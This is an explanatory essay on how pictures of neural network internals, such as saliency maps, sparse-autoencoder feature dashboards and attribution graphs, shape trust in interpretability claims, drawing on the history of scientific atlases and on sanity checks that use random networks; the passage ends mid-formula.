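# How pictures of a neural network's insides affect trust in claims about how it works

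## What pictures do researchers make of a neural network's insides?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. Researchers publish many of their findings as pictures, such as heat maps over photographs, dreamlike images that activate a single neuron, pages of highlighted text, scatter plots and wiring diagrams. Such a picture normally accompanies an interpretability claim, a statement about what some part of a network represents or does ("this neuron detects car wheels"). Few readers can check the claim for themselves, so they rely heavily on the picture when deciding whether to believe it. Designers of these displays long wanted them to raise trust. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai and Behrisch (2026) describe that as the explicit mission of visualisation research on AI models, and argue that the field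 now needs to support scepticism as well.

### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies by, which then stay fixed. The values it computes change with every input. The weights and computed values together make up the model internals. A neuron is a single position in one of the network's layers, and its activation is its value for a given input. A layer of 512 neurons therefore produces a vector, or list, of 512 numbers for each input. In a language model, it produces one vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word.

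Anyone who has the model can read all of these numbers. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) remarks that neuroscientists might greatly value the same access to a brain. Working out what the numbers stand for is harder. The obvious approach, giving each neuron a meaning, fails for many neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

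The superposition hypothesis is a popular explanation for polysemantic neurons. It holds that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, and that these combinations overlap and interfere. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, explain that this interference might be tolerable because most concepts are absent from most inputs, and because the number of almost perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimensions. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in other ways.

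A feature is a direction in a network's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and on some sentence their activations are (3, 10, 8). Suppose also that the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) stands for bridges and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for French text. Then

(3, 10, 8) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 10 × (0, 0.6, 0.8)

and the sentence has a bridge activation of 5 and a French activation of 10. The second neuron's value of 10 is 4 from bridges and 6 from French, which is why that neuron would look confusing by itself. Bricken and colleagues write the general form as x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where x is the activation vector, each d is a direction of length one, each f is the activation of that feature on that input, and b is a constant offset.

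In practice researchers don't know the directions beforehand, so they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find them. Its first layer computes an activation for every feature in a large dictionary and sets negative values to zero. Its second layer multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results to approximate the original vector. Training minimises the squared error of that approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations, so most features end up at zero on most inputs. In the example, one could also describe (3, 10, 8) as 3 of the first neuron, 10 of the second and 8 of the third. That takes three features whose activations total 21, while the bridge-and-French version takes two features whose activations total 15, so its penalty is lower.

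Bricken and colleagues turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. They accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so a picture that shows only features leaves out up to 35%. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes one feature as a specific combination of neurons that activates at a mention or a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the company increased that feature's strength, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact.

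### Six kinds of picture

A saliency map is a heat map over an input, most often a photograph. Making one requires a trained network, one input and one output to examine. In the simplest version, a program computes how much the output score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and the pixels with the largest values appear brightest. People use the result to support claims such as "the network classified this as a wolf because of the snow". Barez and colleagues stress that the map doesn't show how the network represents those pixels or what it does with them in later layers.

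In feature visualization, researchers create an optimised image, without using a photograph, to excite a chosen neuron or feature in a network. Typically, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the activation. Without constraints, this tends to produce something close to static, so researchers add some. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions limiting abrupt variation across the image and requiring agreement with a separate image-generating model. The resulting picture doesn't depict anything in particular, but it may be crowded with eyes, fur or wheels, which supports the claim that the neuron detects them.

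To make a feature dashboard, software runs the network over a large dataset and records where one feature is active. The dashboard shows the examples that activate the feature most, with each token shaded by its activation. It also shows a histogram of the activations, the output words that the feature makes more or less likely, and a short label. Bricken and colleagues published examples and output effects for every feature in 90 dictionaries. The label is the claim about the feature, for example that it is the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

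Feature maps show thousands of features at once. Each feature is a direction with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and an algorithm, usually t-SNE or UMAP, places it as a point on a flat page, keeping neighbouring features close together where possible. Bricken and colleagues ran UMAP on their 4,096 features together with 512 from a smaller dictionary. Researchers use clusters on such a map as evidence for claims about how the model organises features, for instance that features for legal language lie close together inside it.

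An attribution graph is a diagram of how a network arrived at its next word on one prompt. The prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet", which should continue with "are" although the nearest noun is singular. Researchers break the activity of the layers into features, estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the final word, and draw the contributions as arrows. They often also group similar features into one box and name it. The graph supports a claim about mechanism, such as that a feature for plural subjects raised the score of "are". Barez and colleagues distinguish this from an older line of work that looks for the parts of a network sufficient to reproduce a behaviour over a whole dataset. A graph of one prompt is weaker evidence about how the model handles plurals in general.

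Artistic renderings, such as glowing webs, galaxies of dots and brains made of circuitry, illustrate news stories, company announcements and book covers. Some show real weights or activations in decorative form, while others show only an illustrator's idea of a network. These renderings rarely support a stated claim, but they appear beside text that makes claims, and they can leave the impression that the network is orderly, brain-like or already well understood.

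### From numbers to picture

To make any of these pictures, someone chooses what to show, transforms it to fit on a page, draws it and labels it. Each step requires a decision by a person or by an algorithm that a person picked.

| Picture | Choosing | Transforming | Drawing | Labelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency map | Which input and which output | Which attribution method | Colour scale, opacity over the photograph | A caption that names the bright region |
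| Optimised image | Which neuron or feature | Which constraints on the image | Which of several runs to print | A word for what the image resembles |
| Feature dashboard | Which feature, which dataset | Dictionary size, sparsity penalty | How many examples, from which activation range | A phrase from a person or a language model |
| Feature map | Which features or activations | t-SNE or UMAP, and its settings | Point colours, zoom | Names for clusters |
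| Attribution graph | Which prompt | Which features, which influences to drop | Layout, grouping | Names for groups |
| Artistic rendering | Which idea to convey | Whether to use any data | Style, light, colour | A headline or caption |

The Golden Gate Bridge feature shows how many choices researchers make before a reader sees a picture. Templeton and colleagues worked on the middle layer of the model, partly because training there took less computation than on the alternative they considered and partly because they expected to find abstract features at that depth. They picked this feature and three others for their first demonstration because the interpretations were straightforward, and they say so. The excerpts shown come from the 20 texts that activate the feature most strongly, and readers can click through to a larger random sample.

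The transformation was the sparse autoencoder. The team set the weight of its sparsity penalty at 5 because dictionaries with a low loss at that setting tended to contain interpretable features, though they express little confidence that this is the best way to judge a dictionary. So the team had already favored readable results before anyone looked at this feature. Transformations can also remove information. Voss and colleagues sometimes show how a neuron depends on neurons two layers back by multiplying the weights of the two layers and ignoring the nonlinear step between them. One neuron detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture, and certain earlier neurons excite it in some contexts and inhibit it in others. These effects cancel in the multiplication, so the diagram shows almost no connection even though the connection is strong.

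Researchers choose the conventions for drawing a network's insides, and these choices are often harmless. Two sensible examples use color. Templeton and colleagues shade tokens from white (no activation) to orange (the strongest activation). Voss and colleagues compress a neuron's many input channels into three and show those as red, green and blue.

Researchers also label their pictures, using either images or words. Voss and colleagues place optimised images beside the weights in their diagrams, and liken them to automatic variable names for neurons. Any error in such an image carries over to the diagram it labels. Verbal labels can be too narrow. "Golden Gate Bridge" fits the feature's strongest activations very well, but Templeton and colleagues report that weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The online notes *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*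 object that naming a feature after its strongest examples "gives a false sense of security". In the experiment that *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes, participants reported more understanding and more trust when a language model's written explanation accompanied the visualisation.

None of the four steps tests whether the label is right. Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. Most pictures belong to the first two stages, so a finished picture with a label is still a hypothesis. They complain that researchers in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

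### Trust in a model, an explanation or a claim

"Trust" can mean three things here. Trust in a model is the expectation that it will do a particular job when something is at stake. Trust in an explanation is the belief that a display accurately accounts for what the model did. *Trust in AI* (2022) calls this a "second trust problem" on top of the first. Similarly, *Transparency and Trust in Human-AI-Interaction* (2020) treats the explanation interface both as a go-between for the model and as something people trust or distrust in its own right. Trust in an interpretability claim is belief in a statement about the model's internals, regardless of the display in which the reader first saw it.

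An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the network actually computes. Researchers can roughly measure the faithfulness of a sparse autoencoder by replacing the model's real activations with the reconstructed ones and checking how well the model performs. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features, after which the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against inferring faithfulness from a good label or a useful feature. A feature might predict whether a review is favourable, let an engineer make the model's text more favourable, or be what the model itself uses to judge reviews, and each of these claims needs its own test. Even for the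 label, Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a handful of selected examples that strongly activate the feature to be weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from predicting the feature's activity on new examples, including near misses chosen to test the label.

An invented case shows how the three kinds of trust can differ. A hospital buys a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and is right on 94% of scans. Each result comes with a saliency map that highlights the lungs. An engineer then claims that the network's feature 812 responds to a small letter that the hospital's portable scanner prints in the corner of its images. The hospital uses that scanner for the sickest patients, who cannot leave their beds, so the letter predicts pneumonia. The engineer pastes the letter onto 200 scans of healthy lungs. Feature 812 becomes active on 197 of them, and the network reports pneumonia on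 most. When the engineer suppresses the feature, those false reports disappear.

The engineer's claim deserves a good deal of trust. The saliency map deserves very little, because it highlights the area a doctor would hope to see highlighted, while the model's verdict depends on a letter in the corner of the image. The model will probably keep being right in this hospital as long as the scanning routine stays the same, but nobody should rely on it in a hospital without such a scanner. A doctor who believes the map will trust the model more than one who believes the engineer.

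Warranted trust is trust in proportion to the evidence that a claim is true or a model is reliable. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) gives a causal version of the idea, in which trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Its counterexample is trust based on a polished interface. A developer with a large budget may produce both a polished interface and an accurate model, so the two tend to go together, but a user who trusts the model because of its interface would keep trusting it if its predictions got worse. The paper proposes measuring trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Researchers can test an interpretability claim the same way, by showing people the picture from a network in which the claim is false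 and seeing whether their belief drops.

User experiments seldom test whether people believe a specific claim about a network's insides. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, studied how a model's accuracy and the truthfulness of its explanations separately influence trust. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, collected separate ratings of trust in the model and satisfaction with the explanation, neither of which would show whether a doctor believes the engineer about feature 812.

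## How did scientific atlases earn their readers' trust?

Long before neural networks, scientists had to win trust for pictures of things their readers could not inspect. One of their main tools was the atlas, a large book of carefully chosen images that showed people in a field what its objects look like, from plants and skulls to clouds and the tracks of elementary particles. In *Objectivity* (2007), a history of these books from the eighteenth century to the early twenty-first, Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison found that atlas makers offered readers quite different reasons for trust, and that scientists of one period could regard images as distorted that an earlier period had admired as accurate.

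No two livers are alike, so an atlas maker must choose which one should represent the liver. Daston and Galison's 1992 article *The Image of Objectivity*, from which the book grew, introduces the term "working object" to describe a manageable, shared stand-in for natural things that vary too much to compare directly. It may be an atlas picture, a type specimen in a museum or a standard laboratory process. An atlas picture also replaces objects that most readers will never see. Few readers of the French pathologist Jean Cruveilhier's atlas of diseased organs, which began to appear in 1829, could have checked a plate against a real organ. Cruveilhier argued for drawings partly because the organs were rare and pickling changed their form and colour.

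### Three virtues and three fears

An atlas maker needs a rule for choosing what to show and how to draw it, and readers must have a reason to accept the result. Daston and Galison call such rules epistemic virtues, meaning norms of good conduct for people who seek knowledge. In his 2019 talk *Epistemic Virtues*, Galison links each virtue to a fear about how knowledge might go wrong.

Eighteenth-century atlas makers feared getting lost in accidental detail. Someone who drew a clover half eaten by moths would record the damage and miss the form common to all clover. The remedy, which Daston and Galison call truth-to-nature, was for an experienced scholar to work out that form and have an artist draw it. For an atlas of 1747, the Leiden anatomist Bernhard Albinus cleaned and propped up a skeleton, then checked the position of its bones against a thin man who stood naked beside it. *Objectivity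 and Representative Practices across Artistic and Scientific Visualisation* (Ambrosio, 2015) describes how the artist, Jan Wandelaar, then drew the skeleton from 40 Rhenish feet away, about 12.5 metres, through a grid of 7.3-centimetre squares. A second grid, ten times finer, let him add detail without the distortions of a close view.

After all this measuring, Albinus had the drawing improved. He had picked a skeleton he found strong, agile and beautiful, and he wrote that its less perfect features "were mended in the figure". He saw no conflict between measuring the skeleton and correcting the drawing, because he wanted a picture of the perfect skeleton, and the one in his workshop only approximated it. He asked readers to trust his judgement of what a perfect skeleton looked like.

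By the middle of the nineteenth century many more scientists were publishing ideal forms, and these conflicted. Scientists had long supervised their artists, but now they began to distrust their own theories and tastes as well. They responded with mechanical objectivity, which required them to restrain themselves and let a fixed procedure put the object on the page. Photography suited this approach, as did tracing and self-recording instruments, and a disciplined person could even practise it with a pencil. In a chapter of *Objectivity in Science* (Padovani, Richardson and Tsou, 2015), Galison gives the example of an atlas of microscope drawings compiled in the 1850s by the Leipzig physiologist Otto Funke. Funke included yellowed edges and distorted corners because he had seen them, even though he knew they came from the optics and the sample. In 1896 M. Allen Starr replaced drawings of nerve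 cells with photographs, arguing that all such drawings "involve a personal element of interpretation", which Albinus would have considered a merit.

A fixed procedure still leaves choices to whoever sets it up. For a 1902 atlas of tissues, the anatomist Johannes Sobotta sometimes cut up photographs of two or three specimens, reassembled them into a mosaic and used that to control the artist's drawing. He assured readers that the artist had no room for "subjective alterations", but Sobotta still used his own judgement in making the mosaic.

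Accurate pictures of individual specimens created new problems. A doctor could not tell from a picture of one skull whether an odd shape was a tumour or a normal variation. Atlas makers responded by collecting normal variations, but there was no natural point at which to stop. Unretouched pictures also preserved artefacts left by instruments. In the twentieth century many scientists therefore openly relied on experts to interpret pictures again, a virtue that Daston and Galison call trained judgment. Galison's examples include an atlas of electroencephalograms, which record the brain's electrical activity. Its makers offered to teach people in several weeks to tell one kind of epileptic seizure from another. Astronomers who mapped the sun's magnetic field argued that they could recognise their own machines' artefacts, while the reader of a raw printout could not. These experts asked for trust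 because others could take the same training and people who had it reached the same verdicts, whereas the idealising sages of the eighteenth century had claimed a special gift.

All of these pictures show something that existed before the picture did. The book's last chapter turns to images that people make to do something, a change Daston and Galison describe as a move from representation to presentation. In one version, which they call "nanofacture", an engineer moves tiny structures about under a scanning microscope and uses the image as part of the equipment, much as a surgeon uses a camera probe. The engineer cares about the image's likeness mainly as far as it helps with the job.

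### Arthur Worthington's splashes

Daston and Galison open the book with a physicist who publicly reconsidered 20 years of his own pictures. From 1875 Arthur Worthington studied what happens when a drop hits a surface. In ordinary light the stages pass too fast for the eye to separate, so he worked in near darkness and lit each drop with a single electric spark. He explains the timing in *The Splash of a Drop*, the printed version of an 1894 lecture. A drop and an ivory ball began to fall at the same moment, and the ball struck a plate and broke a circuit, which set off the spark. If the ball was falling one foot, lowering the plate by a quarter of an inch made the next spark come about 0.0026 seconds later in the splash.

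He drew the image the flash left on his eye, repeated this with fresh drops until he had studied that stage, then moved on to a later one. One series of 30 drawings covers about a twentieth of a second and shows a drop of mercury hitting glass after a three-inch fall. The drop flattens and shoots out about 24 rays, which join in pairs to make 12 lobes. Then the liquid runs back to the middle and rises in a column.

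The drops varied in how they behaved, partly because each one stuck a little differently to the glass that held it. So Worthington made many drawings of each stage and picked a set that formed a continuous sequence. He was guided by the theory that surface tension breaks a ring of liquid into evenly spaced drops, as it does a thin jet of water. He warned his audience that the result was "not a mechanical record" and that they were relying on a fallible human historian.

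In the spring of 1894 Worthington and a colleague, R. S. Cole, finally photographed splashes. The old type of spark, when bright enough for the camera, lasted four or five thousandths of a second and blurred the picture. They switched to a Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, whose spark probably lasted less than ten millionths of a second. The photographs confirmed many details of the drawings but showed much less regular rays. When Worthington went back to his original drawings, he found many lopsided splashes that he had left out because no irregularity ever occurred twice. He had kept in mind an ideal splash, which he called an "Auto-Splash" and which might never occur in reality.

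Selection explains only part of the regularity in Worthington's drawings, since some of it was already in what he saw before he drew anything. He reported that when he flashed one of the irregular photographs on a screen, most people saw a regular, symmetrical star and were surprised when they examined it in steady light. In several cases he watched a splash while the camera recorded it and noted "quite regular", but the photograph showed that it wasn't. He suspected that observers attend to a stretch of evenly spaced rays and imagine the rest, though he admitted that the darkness made it hard to see well.

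Daston and Galison use Worthington to illustrate a change of outlook, in which the search for an ideal form behind the variations went from being a virtue to being a defect of perception. His lecture supports this less neatly than they suggest. They take his phrase "objective view" to mean a picture that keeps every asymmetry, but he used it for photographs that show the lit surface of a splash. He remarked on the irregularity while discussing a different kind, shadow photographs, which show only an outline. They also write that he told his audience to discard the earlier drawings, but in the lecture he presented the drawings at length and counted only a few new points that the photographs had revealed. Most of the photographs also reached readers as engravings made by hand. His later work fits their account better. The title page of his *A Study of Splashes* (1908) advertises 197 illustrations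 from instantaneous photographs.

The drawings were good evidence about the mechanism of a splash, since its rim does break up into rays and drops, but poor evidence about how much one splash differs from another. Those differences mattered for the physics too. The number of arms had varied in a way that puzzled Worthington for years, and the photographs helped to explain that it varied because a splash throws up successive sets of arms that differ in scale.

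### What readers learn to see and to ignore

Some structures are obvious to any viewer, like the cells in Robert Hooke's drawing of cork, but most scientific pictures depend on conventions that readers have to learn. Worthington told his audience that the white patch in the middle of certain drawings stood for the original drop, and the white around it for raised liquid that caught the light. Two of Albinus's plates show a rhinoceros grazing behind the skeleton. Readers could safely ignore it because they knew the scenery in such plates was ornament. But nothing in the engraving distinguishes the parts of the skeleton that Albinus measured from the parts he mended, and a reader who skipped the preface would not have known that he had mended any.

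The historian Martin Rudwick's 1976 article *The Emergence of a Visual Language for Geological Science* describes how geology acquired such conventions between 1760 and 1840. On a geological map, a patch of colour marks the rock below ground, even where soil hides it. A geological section shows a vertical slice through the ground. Geologists infer most of that slice from rock exposed at the surface, and they often stretch the vertical scale to make thin layers visible. Experienced readers allow for the stretching and look at the order and tilt of the layers, but a beginner may think that the hills are really that steep and that somebody observed the slice as a cliff. Rudwick called this a visual language because a community has to learn it together, and fluent users easily forget how much theory it contains.

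Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science, gave a more combative account of why pictures carry authority. Laboratories turn materials into what he called inscriptions, such as graphs, photographs, maps and tables. Inscriptions stay the same when they are moved, so a scientist can collect them from many places and lay them side by side. In the 1990 essay *Drawing Things Together*, Latour argued that whoever assembles the largest number of well-aligned inscriptions in one place wins a controversy. On this view, a picture persuades mainly because a doubter would need an equally large collection to oppose it.

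Other researchers have tested part of this idea, known as the graphism thesis, by measuring journal pages. In 1984 the statistician William Cleveland surveyed 57 journals and found that graphs filled between 0% and 31% of the page area, with far more in the natural sciences than in mathematics or the social sciences. In 2000 Laurence Smith and colleagues compared the use of graphs in seven disciplines with how "hard" people consider each discipline. The correlation was 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match), and across ten fields within psychology it was 0.93. In a 2006 follow-up, the harder sciences also used more photographs and other illustrations, but the use of tables and equations showed no systematic relation to hardness.

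These correlations are very high, but they rest on seven and ten data points, and they don't show that graphs produce a science's reputation. Physicists may have more data that suit a graph. The surveys also measured pages and the standing of whole disciplines, not whether a picture makes a reader believe a particular claim. Psychologists have tested that directly by showing people brain scans and charts.

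David Kaiser's *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005) follows the line drawings that Richard Feynman introduced in 1948 to keep track of long calculations about electrons and light. Physicists use them mostly for calculating. Each line and junction stands for a factor in a formula. A physicist draws the possible diagrams for a process, translates each into mathematics and adds up the results. More complicated diagrams contribute much less to the total, so physicists can usually stop safely after the simplest ones. Kaiser calls the diagrams "paper tools", a term from the historian Ursula Klein, because physicists work with them on paper much as they work with instruments in a laboratory.

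The lines in Feynman diagrams look like the paths of particles, although the theory does not say that particles follow them. Kaiser found that physicists mostly learned the diagrams in person from others who already used them, and that different groups then adapted them to different purposes. Physicists kept drawing them for the strong nuclear force, even though complicated diagrams could matter as much as simple ones there and the original method of calculation no longer worked. Kaiser attributes this partly to the diagrams' resemblance to photographs of real particle tracks. A newcomer cannot tell from the page whether the diagrams that the author left out were negligible.

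### What historians dispute

One objection to the three-part scheme is that the periods overlap. In one of Daston and Galison's own examples, the anatomist William Hunter published portraits of individual bodies in 1774, long before photography. Field guides to birds and plants still show an ideal member of each species, according to a 2008 review in American Scientist. Galison accepts the overlap in his chapter for Padovani and colleagues, writing that mechanical objectivity "supplemented but did not eliminate" the older ideal. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the scheme more a list of options than a sequence of eras.

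Ambrosio argues that Daston and Galison give artists too small a part when they describe eighteenth-century artists as subordinate to the scientists who directed them. Albinus's atlas is devoted to ideal types, yet its rhinoceros is a portrait of one particular animal, Clara, whose travels around Europe had made her famous. The artist, Wandelaar, had been drawing rhinoceroses for years and had already corrected the standard picture of the African species. Ambrosio reads the portrait as his resistance to the anatomist's rules. The evidence for resistance is indirect, since Albinus himself defended the animal in print as rare, pleasing and correctly proportioned, but it does show that more than one person's purposes shaped the plate.

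In *Let's not talk about objectivity* (2015), the philosopher Ian Hacking denies that objectivity is a virtue. He calls it the proclaimed absence of some vice, and would rather discuss particular cases than objectivity in general. Daston and Galison had already written in 1992 that every form of objectivity is negative, because each opposes a particular kind of subjectivity. But they added that mechanical objectivity also demanded positive qualities, such as patience, exactness and an appetite for work. The remaining disagreement is about whether those qualities count as objectivity. For a reader of pictures, Hacking's approach means asking which specific fault a procedure prevents.

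The American Scientist review also points out that images are only one route to objectivity, and that statistical analysis mattered just as much. Daston and Galison acknowledge other techniques, including statistics and blinded clinical trials, and say they chose images because image-making is older and more widespread than any of these. Atlases and their prefaces are good evidence of what their makers did and the reasons they gave, but much weaker evidence of how many readers found those reasons convincing.

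### The same virtues in pictures of neural networks

In the 2019 talk, Galison discussed neural networks as classifiers whose workings scientists cannot question, but he did not discuss pictures of their insides. The discussion below therefore applies the scheme to those pictures and does not report a finding by the two historians.

When researchers print the clearest of several optimised images for a neuron, or choose one perfect sentence to represent a feature, they are doing roughly what Albinus did and appealing to truth-to-nature. The picture can be very useful if the neuron really has one main role. The approach fails for a polysemantic neuron, which has no single ideal form, but a researcher can still print a clean example of any one of the things that activate it. Readers never see the examples that the researcher rejected, just as Worthington's readers never saw the lopsided splashes.

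Galison describes a related danger in the work of the Event Horizon Telescope, a project to make images of black holes. Its data are so sparse that the team cannot produce a picture without assuming something about what it should look like, but if they assume too much, they risk seeing their own expectations. To reduce this risk, the imaging groups worked in secret from one another before comparing results, and they also varied their assumptions. Optimised images raise the same problem, because some of what the viewer sees comes from the constraints that make them legible. Interpretability researchers could also vary their constraints and publish the different versions of an image.

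A dashboard that software fills with randomly sampled examples, for every feature in a dictionary, is trusted for its mechanical objectivity. Its advantage is that nobody has picked out the flattering cases. But automatic pages also preserve artefacts. A feature may exist because of how the sparse autoencoder was trained and not because the model uses it, and its page will look like all the others, much as the yellow edges in Funke's drawings looked like part of the crystal. People also chose the dataset, the dictionary size and the penalty before the software ran, just as Sobotta made choices before the artist began drawing. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 65 years without sleep to look through a dictionary of 34 million features. In practice, then, someone still selects which features to show, and readers may trust that selection as if it were automatic.

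Readers of an attribution graph with grouped and named boxes rely on the trained judgment of the researcher who drew it. The researcher has studied many features and claims to know which belong together and which arrows are noise. Somebody has to simplify the graph, since a raw one can be unreadable, and the researcher's claim may be correct. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the researcher is skilled or is seeing the groups they hoped to find. A neurologist who reads electroencephalograms has taken a course, can compare verdicts with colleagues and can find out whether the patient has seizures. Interpretability researchers have no comparable training with an established record. A partial substitute would be to give the ungrouped features to a second researcher who has not seen the names and check whether the same groups appear.

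Publications often mix these appeals. Anthropic's presentation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature combined selected examples, a random sample and a label the researchers chose. The company also used the feature as a tool, strengthening it to change the model's replies. The replies did change, which is good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes, but much weaker evidence that the label covers everything that activates the feature.

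## When is a striking picture evidence by itself?

The makers of scientific atlases asked readers to trust their judgement, restraint or training. Some pictures seem to need no trust in anyone, because it is hard to see how they could look the way they do if what they show weren't real. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn argue that such pictures are among the most reliable evidence available to a science as young as interpretability.

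### The signal of structure

Olah and Jermyn base their case partly on the fact that numbers can be misleading too. The four small datasets in Anscombe's Quartet have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation, yet look completely different when plotted. Researchers in mature fields can rely on summary statistics because they know what each number measures and have only a few hypotheses to tell apart. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether "feature" is the right basic unit, so they can measure something carefully and learn nothing about the property they meant to study. Olah and Jermyn report that statistics for a new way of training dictionaries looked promising to their own team, which found that they were misleading only when it inspected the features.

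Their argument for trusting certain pictures has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The picture contains a pattern far too complex and detailed to be noise.
2. The pattern cannot come from the instrument, the input or any other outside source.
3. So the pattern reflects some structure in the object of study, even if nobody understands that structure yet.

"Reflections on Qualitative Research" uses the term "signal of structure" for a pattern that the method of observation couldn't have produced. Its first example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope. A flaw in a lens can distort an image, but it can't produce rows of little chambers. Another example is DeepDream, the Google program known for filling photographs with dogs and eyes. A third is the image classifier InceptionV1, which has neurons that respond to curves. The weights between these neurons form an elaborate pattern.

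A significance test checks whether noise could explain a result that somebody predicted. Researchers who rely on a "signal of structure" instead rule out noise after seeing a pattern nobody predicted, because the pattern exceeds the threshold for doing so by orders of magnitude. Olah and Jermyn think the best cases are convincing even when cherry-picked. Hooke, for example, would still have discovered something real if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them.

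They make an exception for saliency maps. Some of these look highly structured, but mostly because the underlying photograph is. They therefore ask for a separate argument or experiment before anyone draws conclusions about the network. The exception also applies to other pictures that depend on more than the network. A feature dashboard also depends on a dataset, an attribution graph depends on a prompt, and a DeepDream picture usually starts from a photograph. The curve-detector weights come closest to showing the network alone, because reading weights requires no input.

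So the second premise is the one that usually needs support, and being unable to think of another source is weak support. A randomised control gives better support. Researchers run the same analysis on a network with random weights, and anything that still appears didn't come from learning.

### Saliency maps of untrained networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this control well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working back from the output, and redrew the saliency maps at each stage. The simplest maps, which show how much each pixel affects the score, changed as they should. But a method called Guided Backpropagation produced maps that did not, and its map of a bird still outlined the bird when the network could no longer recognise anything. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values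 as it traces the score back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures.

With some other methods, the bird stayed visible through several stages, but the signs of the values became unrelated to the originals almost immediately. The signs distinguish evidence for the answer from evidence against it, and a viewer who sees only the brightness of each pixel would miss the change.

Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, an algorithm that marks sharp changes in an image without using a trained model. The researchers explained the similarity using a network with a single layer that slides one small filter across the image. In a uniform region, the same units are active at every position, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge, the pattern of active units and the value both change, so an outline appears even if the filter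 is random.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of photographs distorted this test. If a photograph contains one centred object, a correct map highlights it, and a random network's map may well do the same. The two maps then match even if the method is sensitive to the network. So they joined photographs in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network on a task in which only the espresso mattered. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

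Their evidence is mostly example maps that a reader must judge by eye, but it does show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training. Even so, when a photograph contains a single obvious object, as the bird photograph does, a map that highlights the object is poor evidence about the network, whichever method produced the map.

### Readable features in random language models

Features from sparse autoencoders looked like safer evidence, because it is hard to believe that the method could produce a feature for one particular word or topic that the network doesn't have. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it could, using Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

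They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first used the weights from the start of training, which Pythia's developers had published. In the second, each weight matrix was filled with random values that had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. They also included a version that ought to fail, which kept the trained weights but received a new random vector every time a token appeared.

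They then trained sparse autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text, allowing 32 active features per token, and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1, a large language model, read passages that activated a feature and wrote a label for it. The model then tried to tell passages with the right tokens marked from passages with the wrong tokens marked, using only that label. The score is the probability that it ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

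| Network | Label scores in the 6.9-billion model | Spread of each feature over different tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | High | Grows in later layers |
| Three random versions | Overlap with the trained model | Stays low |
| New random vector for every token | Near chance | High throughout |

The title is broader than the results. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower. This agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. But the gap was smaller in larger models, which are the ones people most want to explain.

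One feature of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on the word "trainers" in passages about a tennis club, medical simulators and running shoes. Its label began by describing nouns for people who train others, but the feature responded to the word regardless of its meaning. A page of its strongest examples would still look very tidy.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate the networks. For each feature they calculated what share p of its total activation fell on each distinct token, and then the entropy of those shares:

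H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

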